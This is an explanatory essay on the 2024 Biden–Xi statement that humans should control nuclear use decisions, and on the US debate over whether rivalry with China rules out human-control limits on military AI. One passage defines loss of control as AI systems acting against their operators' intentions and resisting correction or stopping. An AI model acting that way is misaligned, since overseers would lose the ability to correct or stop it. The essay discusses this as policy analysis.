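# The 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions and what it means for limits on military AI

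## What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence affirmation, the Lima statement, was the two governments' first joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear arms. It is not legally binding, has no inspectors to verify it, and covers one step in a long chain of sensors, software, people and orders.

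The statement matters beyond nuclear policy because people in Washington often claim that the United States cannot accept rules keeping humans in charge of AI-enabled weapons, since China would refuse or break them. If Beijing has already agreed to one such rule, that claim may need qualifying. How much depends on what the two governments put on record and what they did afterwards.

### The US and Chinese texts

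Biden and Xi signed no joint document. Each government published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, which the other did not have to approve. Establishing what both were willing to state in public therefore requires comparing the two readouts.

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed, in softer and broader terms, the need to weigh potential risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

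China published two English texts on 17 November. The main readout, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence but nothing on military AI in general. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a supplement by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which has both the nuclear sentence and one on military AI in general. Han and Yang filed a Chinese-language main readout from Lima for the state news agency Xinhua.

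| Text | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Military AI in general | AI risk and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| US readout, White House | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" |
| Main Chinese readout in English, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The presidents "stressed" the same need, otherwise word for word | Absent | Absent |
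| Main Chinese readout in Chinese, Han and Yang | The presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision (应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定) | Absent | Absent |
| Spokesperson's overview, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The presidents "affirmed" the same need, word for word | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |

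China's principal record of the meeting includes the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons decisions in both Chinese and English. The English version uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but this probably means little. In the Chinese text, the verb that most naturally governs the clause is *queren* ("affirm"), and the ministry's spokesperson used "affirmed" a few hours later.

The sentence on prudent military AI has weaker support. In the main Chinese account, Xi and Biden favoured international cooperation, "AI for good" and human control of nuclear decisions, but there is no mention of caution about AI in other weapons. Anyone who quotes the prudence sentence as a Chinese position is therefore relying on the supplementary overview. The omission is not a disavowal, because the overview is an official text and the spokesperson presented its contents as common understandings from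 the meeting.

None of the four versions of the nuclear sentence contains the word "AI", but each government put the sentence in a passage about AI. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, confirmed that reading to reporters in Lima the same day. He called the statement the first by the two countries on the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine, according to the White House transcript, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A US public radio report, NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) analysis of the summit went slightly further, describing it as the first time China had made such a statement.

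When a reporter told Sullivan that the two sides had obviously negotiated the language in advance, Sullivan did not dispute it. He replied that they had lacked this agreement a year earlier and had it now. The matching English wording also suggests advance negotiation, since two governments summarizing a conversation independently would be unlikely to use the same thirteen words.

### What the sentence covers and what it omits

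Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the satellites and radars that report incoming missiles, the links that carry orders to submarines and silos, or decision-support software, which gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for the person who decides. A state could let an AI system judge whether an attack was under way and draw up a list of responses, and still honour the statement as long as a person chose from the list.

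The United States had already accepted a broader commitment in July 2022, when it joined France and the United Kingdom in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The three governments pledged "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and intelligence, and "executing" covers the transmission of orders. A separate point in the paper addresses procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider courses of action. The Lima text shares the core of the 2022 pledge, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but includes none of these other provisions.

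Neither government has defined "human control" for nuclear use. A working definition is that a person with the information, time and authority to decide makes the decision, and that a machine cannot make it alone. A president with thirty minutes and independent sources of information has fuller control than one with four minutes and a single machine-generated assessment, yet both situations might count as human control under the Lima wording.

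The vagueness extends beyond the Lima statement. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found limited clarity on both national positions and key terms. These terms include "human in the loop", which usually means that a system cannot proceed until a person acts, and "human on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises and can intervene. An earlier SIPRI paper, *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), suggests that states next discuss what Biden and Xi left open, namely the precise level and degree of human control that states require, with clear red lines.

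The Lima texts also left out verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping a commitment. Human control is harder to inspect than missiles in silos because it depends on software, procedure and training inside one of a state's most secret systems. A Federation of American Scientists proposal on AI in nuclear command systems, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, warned that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons. The Lima texts do not provide for exchanging information, create a body to hear complaints, or set a date for a follow-up meeting on the subject.

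### What it binds either state to

The Lima statement is a political commitment, which is a public promise between governments that has no legal force and usually no means of verification. When governments make a treaty instead, they sign it, generally ratify it at home, and accept that a breach violates international law. If one government breaks a political commitment, the other has grounds to complain but little other recourse. Either government can drop the Lima statement without notice, though it would face some embarrassment and lose some credibility, and the other would likely feel free to do the same.

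The wording is mild even for a political commitment. In 2022 the three allies wrote that they "will maintain" human control, whereas in Lima the two presidents affirmed a "need to maintain" it, and the Chinese text uses *ying*, "should". The presidents stated a shared view of what ought to be the case, but neither promised to do anything specific, such as change an existing system or refrain from building a new one.

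The 2022 paper shows how much recourse such promises offer. In January of that year, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In the paper, issued that July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States accused Moscow of reckless nuclear actions and called on it to recommit to the declaration "in words and deeds". They could appeal to the declaration as a standard, but it gave them no procedure for enforcing it.

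The timing also weakened the American commitment. An American president can make a political commitment, or ignore a predecessor's, without the Senate. Donald Trump had won the election earlier that month and would take office on 20 January 2025. Asked whether the outgoing team had any assurance that its successors would implement the understanding on AI, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

The statement still has some force. Biden and Xi publicly took a position on human control of nuclear weapons decisions, and China had taken no such position before. A later Chinese or American official who argued for automated nuclear launch would have to explain the change. This places a reputational constraint on both governments, though outsiders have no good way to measure its strength.

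### The route to Lima

American officials had wanted a commitment like this for at least a year and a half. In a June 2023 speech, covered in the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan set out two aims, which went on to have very different outcomes: to draw China into nuclear arms control talks, and to seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop.

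The two countries held one meeting on arms control. Sun Xiaobo, arms control director at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, met US Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss the NPT, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states, export control and other subjects, according to the ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023). American officials pressed for greater Chinese nuclear transparency and for practical steps to reduce strategic risk, according to a State Department statement quoted in the Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*.

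Nine days later Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House account of the summit, as reported in Arms Control Today's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, listed arms control and nonproliferation among the areas for continuing working-level consultations. But the consultations did not continue, and by May 2024 Beijing had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively to American suggestions, according to a State Department spokesperson cited in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024).

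China confirmed the refusal on 17 July 2024, citing repeated US arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing regards as its territory. The foreign ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, told a press conference that China would therefore "hold off" on a new round. China had already been declining for some months, and the public record does not show whether the arms sales were the whole cause or a convenient one.

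By Sullivan's account, the two presidents had also agreed at Woodside to work together on AI safety and risk. Their officials held the first formal bilateral talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), from the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV. Both the White House and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in their Lima readouts that each government had sponsored a resolution on AI at the United Nations General Assembly that year and co-sponsored the other's.

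Neither government has published the negotiating history, but the nuclear sentence's place in the readouts suggests that it came out of talks on AI rather than the arms-control talks, which had stopped. The content fits this reading, because a statement about AI did not require China to discuss warhead numbers or transparency, which it had been refusing to do. Progress was still uneven, as China had declined in September 2024, two months before Lima, to endorse a conference text from Seoul with similar language on nuclear use.

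### The October 2024 US memorandum and its repeal

Three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration had put a version of the rule into its own instructions to federal agencies. The rule's operative wording is in a companion framework to the document usually cited, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25 and dated 24 October. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* explains that the memorandum called for this framework, which the government released at the same time. It sorted certain uses of AI into three regulated categories, one of them prohibited outright.

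The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) ended its list of prohibited uses with a ban on nuclear uses of AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. The ban was close to the 2022 pledge and much wider than the Lima sentence. Unlike either, it was an order to American agencies rather than a promise to foreign governments. Because it applied only when an agency had that intent or purpose, this clause would not cover officers gradually coming to rely on a machine's judgement without anyone planning it. Elsewhere, the framework required agencies to guard against over-reliance on AI in uses it classed as high-impact.

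Presidents can revoke an order of this sort. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that on any ordinary reading includes the framework. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes NSM-25 as outdated. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons. It provides for a classified annex within 90 days, and outsiders cannot know whether that annex contains a nuclear rule.

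The repeal removed a public, written prohibition, but it is not evidence that American practice has changed. In 2022 the three allies described human control of nuclear decisions as "long-standing policy", so the practice predates the framework and may have outlasted it. The repeal also left the Lima statement formally unchanged, since that statement never depended on NSM-25.

### Human control of other weapons

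Most of the argument over the Lima statement concerns autonomous weapons, which it does not cover. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The US military has used nearly that definition since 2012, when, as FAS reported at the time, a Pentagon directive described a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". By this definition, a drone is autonomous if its crew sends it to search an area and strike whatever it classifies as a tank, but not if a pilot steers it onto the tank.

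A conventional human-control limit is a rule requiring human judgement or approval before non-nuclear weapons use force. Such rules vary in strictness. Under the 2023 version of the US directive, the Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike, and it permits autonomous weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, criticized people for routinely conflating the classes of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

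Loss of control is a different worry, that AI systems will act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and cannot be reliably corrected or stopped. This could happen to a serious degree with an office system that has no access to weapons, and it has not happened when an autonomous weapon destroys exactly the targets its commander wanted. The distinction matters for interpreting the Lima statement because a leader might insist on human control of nuclear weapons out of fear of losing control of AI, or simply to prevent anyone else from having the authority to launch.

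The White House uses a related term, "controllability", in NSPM-11 and defines it as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed. A system could meet that definition even if people corrected it only after it had acted. That may be adequate for a software agent, but it would not be for a nuclear launch, because no one can undo a detonation.

The race argument is the claim that the United States must not accept limits that require human control, because China will not accept or keep them and would gain an advantage. It combines a prediction about Chinese behaviour with a judgement that, in combat, forces that wait for a human lose to forces that do not. A brief version of the prediction appears in the opening of NSPM-11, where Trump blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI while America's competitors deployed autonomous technologies "with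 little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum does not name China or give an example.

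## The case that competition with China rules out human-control limits

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, put the race argument in its bluntest official form on 9 January 2026. In an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not quite do what the people responsible for them intend. Officials and analysts usually state only a step or two of the argument at a time. Assembled from their statements, it runs:

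1. Autonomy gives a real military advantage.
2. China will refuse a human-control limit, or accept one and break it unseen.
3. A limit that only the United States keeps therefore costs the United States that advantage.
4. That cost outweighs the safety the limit would bring.

The conclusion is that the United States should accept no such limit.

Americans were making versions of this argument well before Lima. In Mind Matters' *US Military Updates Autonomous Killer Robot Policy* (2023), a writer whose book is titled *The Case for Killer Robots* argued that technology wins wars and deters adversaries, and that China and others were developing autonomous systems too. Experts told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's 2023 directive had made autonomous weapons easier to approve, which the outlet called great news for anyone worried mainly about falling behind Russia and China. When Biden and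 Xi announced talks on AI that November, critics quoted by The Washington Times (2023) said Biden must not trust China to keep any deal.

### The advantage of autonomy

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the most concrete examples in early 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target in time, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that autonomously shot down drones over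 a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Large numbers of weapons create a similar problem. DroneXL (2026) reported that in early 2026 China's military showed a single operator controlling 200 drones. If that operator had Michael's 90 seconds and had to approve each drone's attack separately, each decision would get less than half a second. A rule requiring approval would either slow the swarm or make approval a formality. The demonstration does not prove that the drones chose their own targets, since one person can direct a large formation and still decide what it attacks. Autonomy also helps when an enemy jams communications, because a drone that depends on a distant pilot is of little use once it loses the link.

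Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Michael's opponent in the dispute, accepted much of this. He wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The two men therefore disagreed less about whether autonomy has military value than about when a military can trust it. Michael's examples also favour his case, because they involve machines shooting at incoming machines. They offer little evidence of how autonomous weapons would perform in an attack on a town, where they would have to tell soldiers from civilians.

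One compromise is a limit with exceptions for cases like missile defence. Michael says Anthropic offered him exceptions for the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, but he turned the approach down because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. This is the argument's best objection to a carefully drafted limit, since a government that agrees to one today may give up uses that nobody has yet thought of. The objection is stronger against a supplier's contract than against a treaty, because governments can write a treaty with procedures for amendment and withdrawal.

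### Chinese refusal and hidden cheating

China says it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but its proposed ban is narrow. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a 2022 Chinese working paper that defined the prohibited class by five traits, including lethality and full autonomy. A weapon must have all five to fall under the ban, so a designer can avoid it by removing one. In the institute's reading, this lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while keeping room for autonomous weapons under some human supervision. An American official who already distrusts China could conclude that a ban would change little even if China signed it.

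Evidence of outright refusal is less one-sided. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that both China and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration at an international summit on responsible military AI in Spain in early 2026. That episode therefore cannot show that China is the main obstacle to human-control limits.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, stated the worry about cheating clearly shortly before a planned Trump–Xi summit in September 2026. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) advised American officials to doubt that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" on AI would meaningfully constrain China. The brief also cited growing evidence that Beijing was falling short on farm purchases it had promised in May. Three months earlier, in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*,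 Harding (2026) had called China's appeal to "honor our words" ironic, given its industrial espionage and seizure of islands.

None of these examples involves a limit on weapons, and anyone can check a promise to buy soybeans by counting shipments. A human-control limit would be much harder to check. A drone that waits for approval may be physically identical to one that does not, differing only in a software setting that a crew could change after inspectors left. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum, Trump ordered intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign uses of AI. Spies might catch some violations that way, but satellite images cannot show how a drone's software is set. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so the two governments might not even agree on what counts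 as a violation.

Harding's advice leaves room for some agreements with China. Someone who distrusts guardrails because nobody can verify or enforce them has a reason to accept a limit that inspectors could verify, if anyone devised one.

### The price of one-sided restraint

The rest of the argument is a comparison of risk and benefit. Let *L* be what the United States would lose if China fielded autonomous weapons and the United States did not, *p* the probability that China refuses the limit or cheats, and *G* the safety gained from American restraint. Leaving aside any further benefit from Chinese restraint, the United States does better to reject the limit when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. For example, let *L* be 10 and *G* be 5 on an arbitrary scale. If *p* is 90 per cent, the expected loss is 9 and the United States should reject the limit. If better inspection cut *p* to 30 per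 cent, the expected loss would be 3 and the limit would be worth having. Hegseth, Michael and Harding give no figures for these quantities, so their conclusion rests on judgement.

Michael came close to making the whole comparison in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. A reporter asked why the Pentagon would not promise in writing that Claude would never make final targeting decisions without human involvement. Michael answered that the law and Pentagon policy already barred such uses. He then said the military had to be prepared for "what China is doing" and would never state in writing to a company that it could not defend itself.

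He was willing to acknowledge the Pentagon's existing policies on autonomous weapons in the contract, but not to owe another party a commitment to keep them. He was talking about a supplier, and part of his complaint was that no private company should set rules for the military. His point about China would also apply to a treaty between governments, but that complaint would not.

In his memorandum, Hegseth judges that the harm from moving slowly outweighs the gain in safety. He told the department that "speed wins" and that it should weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. He refers to "adversaries" without naming China, and he does not discuss arms control.

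His stated goal is American "dominance" in military AI, which makes the position harder to change than if it rested on the four premises alone. A government that expects to win a race has a reason to refuse a limit even if its rival would comply, because mutual restraint would take away its lead. In NSPM-11, Trump set a similar goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Proof that China keeps its promises would resolve Harding's worry but might not persuade someone who wants dominance.

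Congress has been more willing to write human judgement into rules for American forces. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the bill does not say what human judgement would involve. The committee was prepared to adopt a rule without waiting for a Chinese promise, though a rule this loose may do little to constrain the military.

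American diplomats have acted in line with the race argument's conclusion. In November 2026, as governments met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules for these weapons. The meeting ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal status unsettled. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes both countries weakening the text, with Russia holding out against the word "negotiate". The account doesn't give the United States' reasons, so it doesn't establish that fear of China drove the American position.

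### Reasons to discount the Lima statement

Hegseth's memorandum, NSPM-11 and Harding's two papers do not mention the Lima statement. Some of the clearest doubts about it come from people who want more limits on AI. The Center for AI Policy, an American group campaigning for AI safety, warned in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* that the statement was not binding and that Trump might hold back from a further agreement, perhaps to gain leverage. It added that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be "far easier to achieve" than one on other autonomous weapons. A defender of the race argument can use all of these points in a fuller reply.

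That reply would begin by pointing out that repeating the commitment alongside Xi required no change in American forces. The United States had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions without asking China for anything in return, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* observed before the Lima meeting, and Sullivan himself said that neither country was about to hand control to AI. China's behaviour that autumn also fits the sceptical reading. Fortune (2024) reported that the Seoul text, which China had declined to endorse in September, called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use them. Perhaps Beijing agreed once the wording was narrow enough to require nothing new of it. Outsiders cannot be sure, because China's plans for automating its nuclear forces are secret.

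Neither government can check the other's compliance, and the first sign of a violation might be a launch. This is a strong reason not to rely on the Lima statement for safety, but a weaker reason to regret making it, since the United States already intended to keep people in charge of nuclear use and gave up no weapon in exchange for China's assurance.

Sceptics can also object that an outgoing president made the promise. Nover noted in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Lima was probably Biden's last meeting with Xi in office. But this objection concerns American reliability, while the race argument depends on what China will do, and Xi was staying in office. The objection also lost force in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

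The most durable objection is that nuclear use is a special case. Handing the launch decision to a machine offers a state little and risks catastrophe, while a faster drone may win a battle. Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, experts had identified nuclear command as a likely point of agreement, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In July 2026, Robin Geiss, the head of the United Nations' disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, but that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. But he also counted human control over the use of force among the agreed principles, so in his view the consensus extends beyond nuclear weapons, at least on paper.

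### A strong version and a weak one

The race argument's second premise can mean two things. The strong version is that no human-control agreement with China is possible. The weak version is that none is possible where a military would give up a real advantage by keeping a person in charge.

Taken literally, the strong version has been false since 16 November 2024, when China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its defenders can reply that a promise isn't a useful agreement if it can't be verified and doesn't require China to give anything up. That is a reasonable standard, but it turns the claim into a prediction that China would reject a limit that required significant concessions and inspections. The best test would be a serious American offer of such a limit. China's suspension of arms-control consultations in 2024 is some evidence for the prediction, although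 Beijing blamed arms sales to Taiwan, and the two sides had not yet discussed inspections of military AI.

The Lima statement poses little difficulty for the weak version of the argument, which predicts that China will accept limits that sacrifice little military advantage. But the argument becomes circular if the only sign that autonomy gives an advantage is that governments have failed to agree, because then no evidence could count against it. Its defenders need a separate test, such as how many seconds a crew has to respond, how many targets it faces, or whether its communications will survive jamming. By those measures, autonomy is clearly useful in defence against a missile swarm and much less useful in a strike on a fixed building that officers have planned for a week.

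The weak version supports the United States refusing limits on some weapons and considering them on others, but it does not support refusing all limits. Justifying a blanket refusal also requires Michael's claim that exceptions do not work because nobody can foresee which uses will matter. Yet Michael also said the Pentagon was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, which suggests that officials can make at least some of these distinctions.

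The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 is a bigger problem for the strong version than the Lima statement was, because it came from an administration whose own officials make the race argument, and its reported subject is military AI in general. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work, so its effect on the weak version is not yet clear. It would count against the weak version if it led both militaries to keep a person in charge of weapons that would fight better without one.

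## The case that the statement shows limits can be agreed with China

Jake Sullivan made the first public case for building on the Lima statement the day Biden and Xi affirmed it. When a reporter asked how imminent the danger was, he replied that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", according to the White House transcript. He said human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a good starting point because the proposition was straightforward. He was worried about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with significant AI capability might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

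Sullivan called the statement a step in nuclear risk reduction, which he distinguished from arms control. Arms control concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers the practices states use to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The two governments could therefore still discuss risk reduction after China had suspended the arms-control consultations. Sullivan said responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, but he was not predicting any and had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry on even with this one.

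Sullivan's reasoning supports three claims against the race argument: the Lima statement is a counterexample to the prediction that China will refuse human-control limits, the statement's principle can be extended to other weapons, and rivals can agree on safety while they compete. Another argument for human control does not depend on China.

### Lima as a counterexample

Sceptics usually object that the Lima statement was too easy to agree on to refute the strong version of the race argument. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that it may look like "low-hanging fruit" but says that there is no such thing with the Chinese government. The sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be visibly departing from Russia's position by agreeing to it. If he is right,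 China accepted a small diplomatic disadvantage, even though it gave up no weapon.

Sullivan worked on the agreement and has an interest in presenting it as hard-won. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported a year before Lima that Beijing already seemed receptive, particularly to renouncing AI command and control of nuclear weapons. Both accounts can be true, since Chinese officials may have accepted the principle early and been slow to affirm it publicly alongside the United States. In that case, the long negotiation is evidence of how hard it was to get a joint statement, not of how much China gives up by following the rule.

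MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support talks with China, but they take this point further in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In their view, neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's, and the two governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". The United States clearly did decide independently, since it had made a broader pledge in 2022. Outsiders cannot confirm that China did, because it had taken no public position before Lima. If both did, the statement is evidence that China will endorse a rule it already favours, but not that it would restrain itself in exchange for American restraint, as most arms-control agreements require.

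The counterexample also doesn't address the worry about cheating. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for wider talks but acknowledges Beijing's poor record on earlier bilateral commitments, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, explains that the deal was flawed because each government promised not to support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" giving its companies an advantage, and neither trusted the other to judge intent. A commitment to human control has a similar weakness. An inspector might confirm that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer first considered the machine's recommendation.

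The 2024 statement weakens only half of one premise of the race argument, the prediction that China would refuse to agree to limits. Autonomy could still give a real advantage, and the United States could still be worse off if it alone kept a limit.

### Extending the principle to other weapons

Several Chinese and American specialists have cited the Lima statement in arguing for wider limits on military AI. Two of the Chinese specialists contributed to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by members of an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of them, Xiao Qian, calls the understanding between Xi and Biden "a valuable precedent" because it shows that national security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of existential importance.

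The most cautious proposals stay close to the Lima wording. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) proposes that the two leaders reaffirm the principle and that their officials resume talks on strategic stability. In those talks, the officials would compare their definitions of human control and identify situations that could lead to its loss. Jiang teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai and belongs to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

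In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026), who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, calls the principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes a formal and ideally binding commitment by the major nuclear-armed states. He would add regular reports by military officials, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation.

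Other proposals would protect nuclear forces from outside interference. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests in Sisson's collection that each country pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and control. Jiang proposes a pledge not to attack the AI systems used in nuclear command and control, including by poisoning their data. Jiang's pledge would cover conventional cyberattacks on those systems as well as attacks that use AI, but it would not protect the other parts of command and control, as Kahl's would.

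Jiang also proposes a staged ban on uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first keep such systems out of disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other states about a worldwide ban, and finally discuss a treaty. Because the ban would constrain hardware as well as decisions, it would test China's willingness to accept limits better than another affirmation of human control would. It might also be somewhat easier to verify than a software setting, though inspectors would still have to check whether a drone carried a nuclear warhead.

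A few proposals cover conventional weapons. Kahl would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between American and Chinese forces, such as when aircraft intercept each other or one ship shadows another. Both sides would give up little military advantage, because avoiding an accidental shot in a routine encounter usually matters more than firing half a second sooner. The rule would not apply in wartime, when autonomy is most valuable. However, an attacker could disguise a surprise attack as a routine encounter, and a military that feared this would probably want an exception for self-defence.

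Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, would go further. His *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) proposes that the two countries encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle, and then extend it to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". In Sisson's collection, he says that in both nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations, a person should either approve the action or supervise with the power to intervene. He would allow some surveillance and supply systems to operate without constant human control. He also warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person often gives only formal approval.

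Sun is more cautious about how to reach wider limits. He thinks discussion of which strategic systems to cover could begin in Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings of scholars, retired officers and other experts. On military matters, he advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues". His work and Jiang's are evidence that Chinese specialists can advocate wider limits in public, but neither scholar can commit the Chinese government to anything.

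The CNAS analysts would move faster. They want Trump and Xi to reaffirm the nuclear commitment, have working-level experts settle what it means in practice, and open talks on conventional weapons. Those talks could cover practical questions, such as what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with one of the other's ships. The United States already has principles to bring to them, in a 2023 international framework that 54 other countries support. An earlier CNAS study, *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), recommended that American policymakers develop criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. Without such criteria, American negotiators would struggle to explain what they were asking China to accept.

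In *Machine warfare is coming*, Yang reports that Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute used an event at Tsinghua to suggest a different kind of limit. Scientists would define critical technical thresholds in military AI, and states would agree to a moratorium on crossing them. Geiss said he would like the United States and China to take up the idea. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese military, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making the rules.

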